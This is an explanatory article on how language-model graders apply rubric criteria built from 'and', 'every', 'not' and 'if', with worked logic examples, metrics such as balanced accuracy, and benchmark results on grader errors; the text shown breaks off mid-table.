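# How AI graders handle "and", "every", "not" and "if" in grading criteria

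## What a grading criterion says and how a model turns it into a verdict

A grading criterion is a written requirement for a piece of work, such as "names the active ingredient" or "does not promise a cure". A rubric is the full set of criteria for one task, with the points for each. Language models now do much of this grading on text that other language models write. One model responds to a task, and another, the grader (many papers say "LLM judge"), decides whether the response meets each criterion. Developers use this method when a task has no single right answer that a program could look up, as with medical advice or a legal memo, and when having experts read every response would cost too much.

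A widely used example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria written by physicians. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta report HealthBench results when they describe their models (Flathers, Nguyen et al., *HealthBench-Psych*, 2026). Graders' verdicts can also be turned into training rewards, which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues used to train small models on medical, legal and financial tasks (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Companies also use graders for monitoring. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) describes how developers estimate the share of a model's responses that violate a safety policy and use those estimates in release decisions.

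### From response to score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, write out the common procedure. A program fills a prompt template with the task, the response and one criterion. The grader returns a short explanation and then a verdict, true or false. The program repeats the call for every criterion in the rubric and combines the verdicts:

score = (points of all criteria with the verdict "met") ÷ (sum of all positive points)

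Some criteria, called penalty items, describe a fault and carry negative points, so a verdict of "met" subtracts points from the response. These points count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator.

One of the prompts that Plesner and colleagues used includes a worked example of scoring. A user asks whether to go to the hospital if unconscious, and the response says to stay at home. The rubric has two items: "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious", worth 10 points, and "fails to give the user accurate information", worth −5. The correct verdicts are "not met" and "met", so the score is −5/10, or −0.5. HealthBench keeps such negative scores for single conversations. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, that only a model's average is limited to between 0 and 1.

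Plesner and colleagues put up to three criteria into one call to save money. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) keeps one call per criterion, so that a judgment on one quality does not affect the judgment on another, and allows a third verdict, "cannot assess". Zhang and colleagues also tried a rating from 0 to 10 in place of true or false. The binary verdict remains the usual choice, and it makes the logic of a criterion matter a good deal, because the grader must choose one of two verdicts even when a response does most of what the criterion requires.

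### The logical forms and the evidence that settles them

An atomic criterion contains a single requirement, such as "gives the dose". Most of the difficulty comes from the small words that build larger criteria from these requirements.

| Form | Example | What proves it met | What proves it unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("and") | Gives the dose and names a side effect | Evidence for both parts | Failure of either part |
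| Disjunction ("or") | Refers the user to a doctor or a pharmacist | Evidence for either part | Failure of both parts |
| Existential ("at least one") | Cites at least one trial | One example | A complete search that finds none |
| Universal ("every") | Gives a source for every figure | A check of every figure | One counterexample |
| Negated existential ("no") | Recommends no antibiotic | A complete search that finds none | One example |
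| Conditional ("if") | If the user mentions chest pain, advises emergency care | The condition is false, or the advice is there | The condition is true and the advice is missing |

Negation by itself swaps the two right-hand columns, because whatever proves a requirement met proves its negation unmet. In logic, "or" is inclusive, so a response that refers the user to both a doctor and a pharmacist meets the second criterion.

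A grader may have to read much more of a response to reach one verdict than the other. It can mark "cites at least one trial" as met as soon as it finds a trial on the first page. To confirm that a response recommends no antibiotic, it has to read the whole response, since the recommendation may be in the last sentence. It also has to read everything to confirm that an "every" criterion is met. A grader that stopped halfway could correctly return "not met" if it had already found an exception, but its "met" would be a guess about the other half.

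A criterion that joins two requirements with "and" is unmet if the response misses either one, and people often find this harsh. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, gives the example "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" in its writing guidance. A response that includes the alphabet but not the count gets "false", although it is half right. That verdict is correct, but one may object to the scoring rule, which gives no partial credit. The suggested remedy is to write two criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) found that splitting such lists moved scores on HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, by up to 15.9 percentage points on affected conversations. A wrong verdict is a different kind of failure, which changing the points cannot fix.

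"None is" and "every one is not" are the same requirement. If no preprint in a report has a certain fault, then any preprint one picks is free of it, so every one is free of it. Conversely, if every one is free of it, a search for a faulty one comes back empty. Logicians write "there exists" as ∃, "for all" as ∀ and "not" as ¬, and the equivalence reads:

¬∃x F(x) is the same as ∀x ¬F(x)

American River College's *Module 0285*, a teaching text, illustrates it with "nothing lasts forever" and the clumsier "everything does not last forever".

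The position of the "not" matters. "Not every preprint has the fault" is a much weaker claim, and one preprint without the fault is enough to make it true. The claims differ in scope, which is the part of a sentence that a logical word governs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification*, the scope of ∀x in ∀xB is B, the formula that follows it. Brackets show scope in formulas, but readers of English often have to infer it. Lecture notes from Northern Kentucky University (2025) restate "No cakes are nice" as "all cakes are not nice", which many people would read as "some cakes are not nice". A criterion worded that way has two readings, so a grader can get it wrong even if it judges every fact correctly.

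A universal requirement such as "every X is Y" is met when there are no Xs, because no counterexample exists. This is called vacuous satisfaction. The University of Alberta's *Vacuously true statements* uses the claim that every living human who is a student at its Augustana campus and three hundred years old is tall. That claim is true, and so is the claim that every such person is not tall, because the two would conflict only if such a student existed. A conditional is also true when its condition is false, so a response to a user who never mentions chest pain meets the chest-pain criterion in the table whatever the response contains.

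All of these forms depend on entailment. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "All three patients recovered within a week" entails "at least one patient recovered", but it does not entail "the drug cured the patients", though a careless reader might give credit for it. A response seldom repeats a criterion's wording, so a grader has to decide whether the response entails what the criterion requires. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on student chemistry answers from a dataset whose makers call the task "rubric entailment" for this reason. A response that never mentions recovery neither entails nor contradicts a claim about it, but in a binary verdict on "states that the patients recovered", silence and contradiction both count as "not met".

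### One criterion with several forms

Real criteria combine these forms. Take this one, for a research report:

"If the report cites preprints, it labels every one of them as such and describes none as peer-reviewed."

A preprint is a paper that its authors have made public before peer review. Let x stand for any work that the report cites. P(x) means that x is a preprint, L(x) that the report labels x as a preprint, and R(x) that the report describes x as peer-reviewed. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the criterion becomes:

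∃x P(x) → [ ∀x (P(x) → L(x)) ∧ ¬∃x (P(x) ∧ R(x)) ]

The part before the main arrow is the condition, or antecedent, that at least one cited work is a preprint. The square brackets enclose the consequent and show that the opening "if" applies to all of it. The consequent is a conjunction of two requirements. Every preprint must be labeled (a universal statement), and no preprint may be described as "peer-reviewed" (a negated existential statement).

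By the equivalence of "none is" and "every one is not", the formula shrinks to:

∀x ( P(x) → [ L(x) ∧ ¬R(x) ] )

The short version drops the opening condition because a requirement about every preprint is already true when there are none. It also shows that a grader should look for even one preprint that lacks the label or that the report calls peer-reviewed. Given the values of P, L and R for each citation, a program could compute the verdict.

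Three invented reports show how it works out.

Report A cites nine works, two of them preprints. It includes "(preprint)" after both and describes neither as peer-reviewed. The condition is true and both requirements hold, so the verdict is "met".

Report B cites twelve works, four of them preprints. It labels all four in its reference list, but its discussion calls one of them "a peer-reviewed trial". The report meets the labelling requirement but breaks the ban on describing a preprint as peer-reviewed. The verdict is "not met", even though the report got seven of eight things right (all four labels and three of the four descriptions). A grader that checked only the reference list would wrongly return "met".

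Report C cites six journal articles and correctly describes them as peer-reviewed. It cites no preprints, so the condition is false and the criterion is vacuously "met". A grader can easily get this wrong by treating the absence of labels as a failure to label. It might also apply "none" to all the citations instead of only the preprints, and then count the six accurate descriptions as violations.

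The formula takes P(x) as given, but in practice someone has to establish it. An unlabelled preprint can look much like a journal article in a reference list, so a report that cites one may look just like Report C to a grader that has only the text. Even a grader that reads "if" and "every" correctly has to know, or look up, what the cited works are to tell the two reports apart.

### Conventions that logic does not supply

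Logic determines what follows from a criterion once its meaning is clear, but not whether a listed example is required or what "met" means when a criterion describes a fault. Benchmarks set conventions for these in the grading prompt. Flathers and colleagues reproduce the HealthBench prompt in full, and three of its rules matter here.

The first covers items with several sentences or requirements. The grader must consider all of them and return true only if the response meets every one. This is the ordinary rule for "and". The prompt has no corresponding rule for "or", but some rubrics need one. Dixit and Hosseini report that HealthBench Professional marks its lists with two stock phrases, "all of the following" and "at least one of the following". A grader that applied the all-parts rule mechanically would treat the two alike. Presumably most graders follow the item's own wording instead,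 but the prompt doesn't guarantee this.

When a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the response need not mention every example. The prompt illustrates this with a criterion about the unpleasant digestive side effects of iron supplements, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". A response that mentions only cramps meets it, although cramps are not on the list. The rule is sensible for "such as" but less clearly right for "including", because a physician who writes "lists the warning signs, including chest pain" may well regard chest pain as essential.

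The verdict on a penalty item depends only on whether the fault is present. In the prompt's example, the item is "fails to give the user accurate information" and the response correctly says that smoking is bad for you. The fault is absent, so the verdict is "not met", which is the good outcome for a penalty item. The grader therefore has to return "false" for a good response, even though it is natural to use "true" for approval.

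Other benchmarks reuse these rules or add to them. *RubricHub* (2026), a rubric dataset, repeats the HealthBench passage on penalty items almost word for word. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, adds a rule for penalty items that mention what a good answer would have contained. Its prompt instructs the grader to treat this as background and judge only whether the fault is present. In *NPCBench* (2026), which covers the care of patients with a cancer of the upper throat, the grader may mark a penalty item "true" only if it can point to specific offending content. Items like "fails to mention" are an exception because the grader cannot point to missing text, so it checks whether the information is absent.

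How much evidence a grader requires is also a convention. Zhang and colleagues ran their graders under two instructions. The conservative one counts a condition as met only when it is directly observable in the response, and the permissive one also accepts what the response as a whole reasonably supports. If a report describes a paper as "posted online last month, not yet through review", a permissive grader would probably accept that the report has labelled it as a preprint. A conservative grader might not, and neither would have made an error of logic. The HealthBench prompt also gives no instruction for cases where an "if" condition turns out to be false, so a grader using it on Report C has to rely on its own understanding of "if".

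### Counting a grader's mistakes

A false pass is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that the response does not meet, and a false fail is a verdict of "not met" on one that it does. "Pass" refers to the criterion, not the response, so a false pass on a penalty item takes points away for a fault the response does not have. Papers differ on this. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, flip the verdicts on penalty items before they compute error rates, so that "positive" always means good for the response.

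Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can mislead when most criteria have the same answer. Collot and colleagues give a case with 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy, so the criterion "violates the policy" is met 83 times and unmet 917 times. The first two rows below use their counts, and the third shows a grader that always returns "not met".

| Grader | Correct "met" (of 83) | False fails | False passes (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
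|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 90% | 75% |
| Always "not met" | 0 | 83 | 0 | 92% | 50% |

The useless grader scores higher than Judge A on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a grader's accuracy on the criteria that are met and its accuracy on those that are not. Judge A is right on 63 of the 83 met criteria (76%) and 784 of the 917 unmet criteria (85%), so its balanced accuracy is 81%. A grader that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever share of the criteria are met.

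Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it better preserves differences between models. The difference a grader measures between two models equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between two rates, the grader's rate of correct "met" verdicts minus its rate of false passes. If two models truly differ by 10 percentage points in how often they violate the policy, Judge A will measure a difference of about 6 points on average and Judge B about 5. Someone who had to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably choose Judge B, which raised 69 false alarms to Judge A's 133.

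Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. A grader that is right on 95% of met criteria and 65% of unmet ones scores 80%, and so does one with the two figures reversed. The first is lenient and the second strict, so they would distort a benchmark in opposite ways. We need both rates to tell whether graders over-credit a particular logical form, meaning that they tend to pass criteria of that form that are not met.

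All of these counts depend on knowing the right verdict. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians independently judged the same responses on 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them. The three frontier models that Plesner and colleagues used as references all agreed on 81.5% of 454 criteria. Some of the counted grader errors are therefore probably real disagreements about medicine or wording. Constructed texts such as Reports A, B and C largely avoid this problem because their writer knows how many preprints they contain.

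## How accurate graders are on one requirement at a time

To tell whether "and", "every" or "not" makes a criterion harder to grade, we need the error rate on criteria without those words. The closest measurement comes from RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 verdicts that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) present in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Of these items, 1,615 come from research reports and average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other 843 come from the logs of coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands, and average about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4%, and adjudicators settled the rest.

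Before the labelling, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, depended on taste, or could not be checked from the text. Their figures therefore mostly describe criteria with a single requirement. Some compound criteria evidently remained, since the annotators' guide has a rule for criteria with several mandatory conditions, and a few of the published grading errors involve lists of required details.

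The best grader on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 led with 89.4%. The two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best graders do about as well as careful people. These averages probably overstate the annotators' accuracy, because the final labels were based on their own verdicts and a mistake that both groups made counts as correct. Weaker graders do much worse, especially on code. The median of the 18 models tested was 90% on reports and 79% on coding logs.

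On reports, graders did best on format (a median of 94%) and worst on logic (87%), which covers chains of reasoning, causal claims and implicit conditions. On coding logs, the medians were 76% for tool use and for following project rules, and 81% for the requested task and for planning. A criterion about tool use can require the grader to check every relevant call in a log of dozens of turns, so it may be a universal requirement even without the word "every". The coding figures are rough because only 145 of the 843 coding criteria are unmet. If these are spread evenly across categories, the tools category has about 16, and one more mistake on an unmet criterion would lower a grader's score in that category by about 3 points.

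### Results for newer graders

The models in RuVerBench date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones have not clearly lowered the error rate. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers judged 2,464 criteria on spreadsheets, slides and other files produced by agents. Two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the verdicts, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The main measure was F1 on unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a grader catches with the share of its "not met" verdicts that are right (1 is perfect). With the same grading software, which lets the grader open the files, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.895 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.892. The newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.849, below even the small GPT-5.4-Mini at 0.883. Its run cost less than half as much as GPT-5.4's, so less checking per criterion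 may explain part of the gap.

Grading accuracy seems to depend more on how hard the evidence is to find than on the age of the model. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the software returned the wrong verdict on 9.2% of all criteria. The error rate was 4.8% for confirming a stated figure and 4.9% for confirming that a required section or file was there, but 15.4% for tracing a value from one part of the files to another and 16.1% for judging visual style. Each of these tasks can be a single requirement.

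Scores on HealthBench are lower. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the physicians' majority on 70% to 80% of the criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), the majority verdict of five graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria) of 0.681. These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on atomic criteria, because the criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's sample run to as many as 481 words, and one that Han and Kim reproduce requires a response to pass two steps. Disagreement among physicians, which Hisada and colleagues also found, probably lowers the scores further.

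At the other extreme, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports no errors for GPT-5.5 on about 250 verdicts with a basic prompt, and eight for Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro made one error with that prompt and 44 with a longer one, which lowered its accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%. Error rates therefore vary with both the model and the prompt, but when the criteria are clear and the grader can locate the evidence, it is reasonable to expect an error rate of 5 to 10% from the best models, provided someone has tested the prompt.

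### Partial evidence and invented demands

Peng and colleagues compared the leading models' wrong verdicts with the human annotators' reasons and found two main kinds of error. In what they call partial satisfaction, the grader treats a fragment of the evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In requirement expansion, the grader adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion.

One criterion required a table row about a study by Domian and colleagues to give the study's title, F-test and treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B returned "met", although the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Another criterion required all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted the report because the report declared that time frame, although some of its evidence was older. GPT-5.4 passed a coding log on a rule about merging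 similar tests into one parameterized test, based on some tests that followed the rule and despite others that did not. In each case, the requirement covered several things, and the grader accepted a partial or approximate match. For the date range and the merging rule, a single counterexample was enough to show that the requirement was not met.

Requirement expansion, in which a grader demands more than the criterion asks, produces false fails. For example, an answer about AI coding tools described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code, as the criterion asked. Claude Opus 4.7 still returned "not met" because the answer had not explicitly called the filters a necessary measure.

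A third kind of error fits neither description well. A criterion required the agent's visible output to be in Chinese, but the agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the output because English matched the user's own message. The grader had applied a general norm of replying in the user's language instead of the criterion. Five of the six cases that Peng and colleagues print are false passes, but the cases were chosen as illustrations, so their proportions don't show how common false passes are overall.

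The three leading models also leaned in different directions:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Permissive | Strict |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Permissive | Permissive |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | Permissive |

On coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps, or conditions that had never arisen, as requirements, while Claude and Gemini sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted partial reasoning and near matches, while Claude required exact facts and formatting. The grading prompts may account for some of this, because the test for reports is whether the response "adequately covers" the criterion and the test for code is whether the assistant "clearly followed" it. But with the same prompts, GPT-5.4 was more lenient on reports than on code, and Claude was stricter.

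Telling a grader to be strict does not reliably stop it from passing requirements that are only partly met. Peng and colleagues added an instruction to accept only explicit and complete satisfaction, then reran six models on a fifth of the items. On coding logs, the instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, which had been a much better grader, by 9.2. A plausible explanation is that it removed false passes from Qwen, which had been too lenient, and added false fails to Kimi, which had been about right.

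### Accuracy by kind of criterion

The categories in RuVerBench are based on subject matter, while those in RubricEval (Pan, Lin and colleagues, *RUBRICEVAL*, 2026) are closer to logical form, such as content that a response must include, content it must exclude, and behavior that depends on a condition. RubricEval contains 3,486 verdicts on responses that nine open-weight models wrote to instructions from earlier benchmarks. The criteria come from the same benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all of them.

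Language models made the labels, in three stages:

1. Four models from different developers (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3.2) graded all the criteria for a response in one call. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
2. The same four models graded each disputed criterion singly and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item joined the easy subset, which has 2,034 items.
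3. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four explanations and judged for themselves. When these two agreed, the item joined the hard subset, which has 1,452 items. Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

Two people then labelled a sample of 160 items, and their verdicts matched the labels on 85.0%.

GPT-4o, long a common choice as a grader, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy subset and 56.0% on the hard one, not far above guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard subset, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. These scores do not rank the graders fairly. o3 helped make the labels used to score it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 belonged to the panel of four whose disagreements define the hard subset. At least one panel member must have been wrong on every item in that subset, so the panel could not have averaged more than 75% there when it gave its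 verdicts. The human check also suggests that many labels are wrong. Because the hard subset contains cases picked for being difficult, the 56% figure does not represent ordinary accuracy.

Pan and colleagues also break down four graders' accuracy by kind of criterion. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of their 13 kinds, with the average of the four graders added.

| Kind of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Average |
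|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Exclusion | 80.4 | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Quantity | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 | 80.6 |
| Ordering | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 | 81.3 |
| Conditional | 78.0 | 84.8 | 71.8 | 80.9 | 78.9 |
| All 13 kinds | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 | 79.1 |

Exclusion ("not") and conditional ("if") criteria are not clearly harder for graders than the other types. Three of the four graders did better on exclusion than on inclusion, and each grader's accuracy on conditional criteria was within 2 points of its accuracy on inclusion. The one striking weakness is GPT-4o's 61.3% accuracy on ordering criteria.

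This may not be settled, however, because a single kind of criterion can mix logical forms. Pan and colleagues' example of inclusion asks whether the text states a recommended stay "for each destination", which is a universal requirement, so the inclusion row is not a baseline of simple criteria. The table also gives only overall accuracy, without separating met from unmet criteria. A grader could often pass responses that break a ban and still have average accuracy in this table.

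A bigger problem is that the benchmark was built from disputed cases. Suppose there are 1,000 inclusion criteria and 1,000 exclusion criteria, and the panel of four models disagrees on 100 of the inclusion criteria and 300 of the exclusion criteria. A grader that is right on 80% of the disputed cases of each kind makes 20 errors on inclusion and 60 on exclusion. The table would show 80% for both, although exclusion caused three times as many errors. About 17% of the 20,685 criteria that Pan and colleagues started with made it into the benchmark, and a comparison of the two kinds would need that percentage for each. The first stage also removed any criterion that all four models misread in the same way, and such shared misreadings are what one would expect if some logical form misled graders in general.

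One result in RubricEval points weakly the other way. Most graders had their lowest macro F1 on its "compositional" instructions, which contain branches, chains of steps and combined demands. Balanced accuracy does not consistently show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had higher balanced accuracy on the hard compositional items (84.4%) than on any other group.

### Shared mistakes and majority votes

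If graders make different mistakes, a vote among them should remove many of those errors. Peng and colleagues compared the wrong verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. They conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion.

Rao and Callison-Burch appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared language-model graders with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers, return a probability for each and write no explanation. Most of the 5,003 judgments were ratings on a scale, such as the quality of a student's essay. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven rating datasets, 84 in all, and checked how three language-model graders had answered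 the same items. Of the graders' 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have done so, judging by how often each grader gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

The two findings are compatible. If two graders were each wrong on 8% of criteria, independently of each other, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of criteria, which is about 4% of the criteria that at least one of them gets wrong. If overlap is measured that way, 16% is low but still about four times what chance would produce. So the graders in RuVerBench probably have correlated errors too, even though most of each grader's errors are not shared.

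Rao and Callison-Burch also examined confident errors on rating scales, where agreement was most likely. Human raters often follow conventions that the written scale omits, so graders have no access to them. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the language models repeated 44% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is less overlap than on rating scales, so a second grader could correct more of the errors.

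Asking the same grader several times helps only with unstable verdicts. If a grader is right with probability *p* on each call, and the calls are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If a single verdict has a 0.8 chance of being correct, the majority of three independent votes has a 0.90 chance. If the single verdict has a 0.3 chance, the majority has only a 0.22 chance, so voting makes a grader that is usually wrong on a criterion wrong more often. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, five votes raised scores by up to 4.3 points on coding logs and by about 1 point at most on reports. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower on coding logs with nine votes than with one. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, where a single vote was occasionally correct but the majority of nine never was. Voting changes little for a grader whose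 verdicts rarely vary. *Rubricon* reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs.

Panels of different models have done less well in tests than in theory, where they look more promising. In theory, three graders that each err on 8% of criteria, with a 16% overlap between the errors of any two, would produce a wrong majority on between 2% and 7%. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel reliably more accurate than its best single member. Pan and colleagues tried a majority vote on human-labelled cases that had split their four graders. The vote was right on 69.5%, while o3 alone was right on 79.9%. Split cases are the worst ones for a vote, and when the four agreed they were right 96.6% of the time. When two further models read the four explanations, the verdicts on which those two agreed were right 85.4% of the time, so the explanations evidently held information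 that a vote count leaves out.

Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence that the panel is right. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which their five graders disagreed most. On ratings of news summaries, this raised a standard measure of agreement among the graders from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The graders' correlation with expert ratings did not detectably change (0.50 before and 0.49 after). The rewriting probably led the graders to read each unclear passage the same way, without using any information about how the experts had read it.

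## Requirements joined by "and"

A grader that stops checking an "and" criterion once it finds one part met will give false passes. The partial-satisfaction errors that Peng and colleagues found fit this pattern, but a wrong verdict alone doesn't show how the grader reached it. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested one explanation, that the grader checks the most prominent part first and stops if it finds support for it.

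Their models judged scientific claims against documents. This task has the same structure as grading, with the claim as the criterion and the document as the response. A model that accepts an unsupported claim has given a false pass.

### Full checking and salient-constraint checking

Liu and colleagues treat a claim as a set of constraints, the separate things it asserts, and compare two ways of checking them. Full checking accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every constraint. A constraint the evidence doesn't address counts against the claim, a rule they call the closed-world assumption. Salient-constraint checking accepts the claim as soon as one piece of evidence supports the most salient constraint. They define salience as how directly the evidence bears on a constraint without being combined with other evidence. In practice, the most salient constraint is the claim's main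 statement, which a reader can check in one place.

Let c₁, …, cₙ be the constraints, c\* the most salient of them, E the set of pieces of evidence, and ⊨ "entails". The two rules are:

- full checking: accept if, for every cᵢ, some pieces of E together ⊨ cᵢ
- salient-constraint checking: accept if some single piece of E ⊨ c\*

One of their documents gives the entry requirements for a breast cancer trial. Patients must be Japanese women with invasive cancer, a primary tumor larger than 2 cm, a HER2-positive tumor (one that makes too much of a certain growth protein) and no earlier treatment. The table applies both rules to three claims about the trial, taking tumor size as the most salient constraint. The first and third claims are shortened from ones in Liu and colleagues' paper. The second is invented to illustrate the kind of false claim found in ordinary benchmarks.

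| Claim | Tumor size | Other part | Full checking | Salient-constraint checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients need a HER2-positive tumor larger than 2 cm | Supported | Supported | Accept | Accept |
| Patients need a HER2-positive tumor smaller than 2 cm | Contradicted | Supported | Reject | Reject |
| Women with a HER2-positive tumor larger than 2 cm may join whatever their ethnic background | Supported | Contradicted | Reject | Accept |

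The two rules agree on the first two claims. Benchmark makers usually produce a false claim by changing something conspicuous in a true one, such as a number, the direction of a trend or the name of a group. A model that checks only the most conspicuous part still gets the answer right, so a high score on such a benchmark can't show that a model checks every part. The third claim can test this because its most conspicuous part is true and another part is false.

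### How models did on the hard claims

To get many claims of the third kind, Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three existing benchmarks: NLI4CT (clinical trial reports), SciTab (tables from computer science papers) and SciVer (charts from computer science papers). For each claim, GPT-5-mini outlined the evidence in three layers. The bottom layer had five observations that anyone can read directly off the page. The middle layer had three context statements, each linking at least two observations, and the top layer had three interpretations, each drawing on at least two context statements. GPT-5-mini then made one context statement or interpretation false, left the observations unchanged, and wrote a claim that matched the false version. One author removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left 583 of 685.

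Eight proprietary models judged these hard claims along with about 200 true and 200 ordinary false claims from each benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's rate of correct rejection was on the hard claims than on the ordinary false ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
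| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, on charts, where it rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but 60.6% of the hard ones. GPT-5.4 had the smallest, from 93.0% to 91.0% on tables, a difference of four claims in 200 that could easily be chance. Still, all 24 figures are drops, and eleven exceed 10 points.

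Larger models did better, but a gap remained. Liu and colleagues also tested the open-weight Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. On tables, with randomness switched off, the drop was 59.5 points for the smallest model and 8.0 for the largest. On clinical trials, the largest model rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims but only 73.4% of hard ones.

A model can show a small drop and still be a poor checker, because a model that rejects nearly everything will also reject the hard claims. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6% of the true claims and GPT-5.4 only 55.9%, while Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 75.6%.

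### Supplying the facts and the links between them

A model might accept a hard claim because it never found the facts that refute it, or because it found them but failed to combine them. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by giving the models the document along with parts of the true version of the three-layer outline.

The observations alone did not consistently help. Correct rejections stayed level on clinical trials, rose slightly on tables and fell on charts. Adding the context statements, which link the observations, helped in all three datasets. Given the interpretations as well, the models rejected almost all the hard claims about trials and tables. On charts they only returned to their unaided level, possibly because the written descriptions interfered with reading the image.

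Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts but can't combine them. That the models have the facts is well supported, since handing over the facts would have helped a model that had merely missed them. That they can't combine them is less certain. An interpretation often states what the false claim gets wrong, so the full outline comes close to supplying the answer. Even a context statement can draw attention to the claim's weak part. Once the model has read "Eligibility is restricted to Japanese women", that part is as easy to check as the tumor size. A model that could combine facts well, but checked only what was easy to check, would improve in the same way.

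### Trading false passes for false fails

If graders skip parts, the obvious remedy is to tell them to check every part. To see what this instruction can achieve, suppose a grader has some confidence in each claim and accepts those above a threshold. It judges five true claims, with confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and five false ones, with confidence 0.85, 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Accepts at or above | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
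|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

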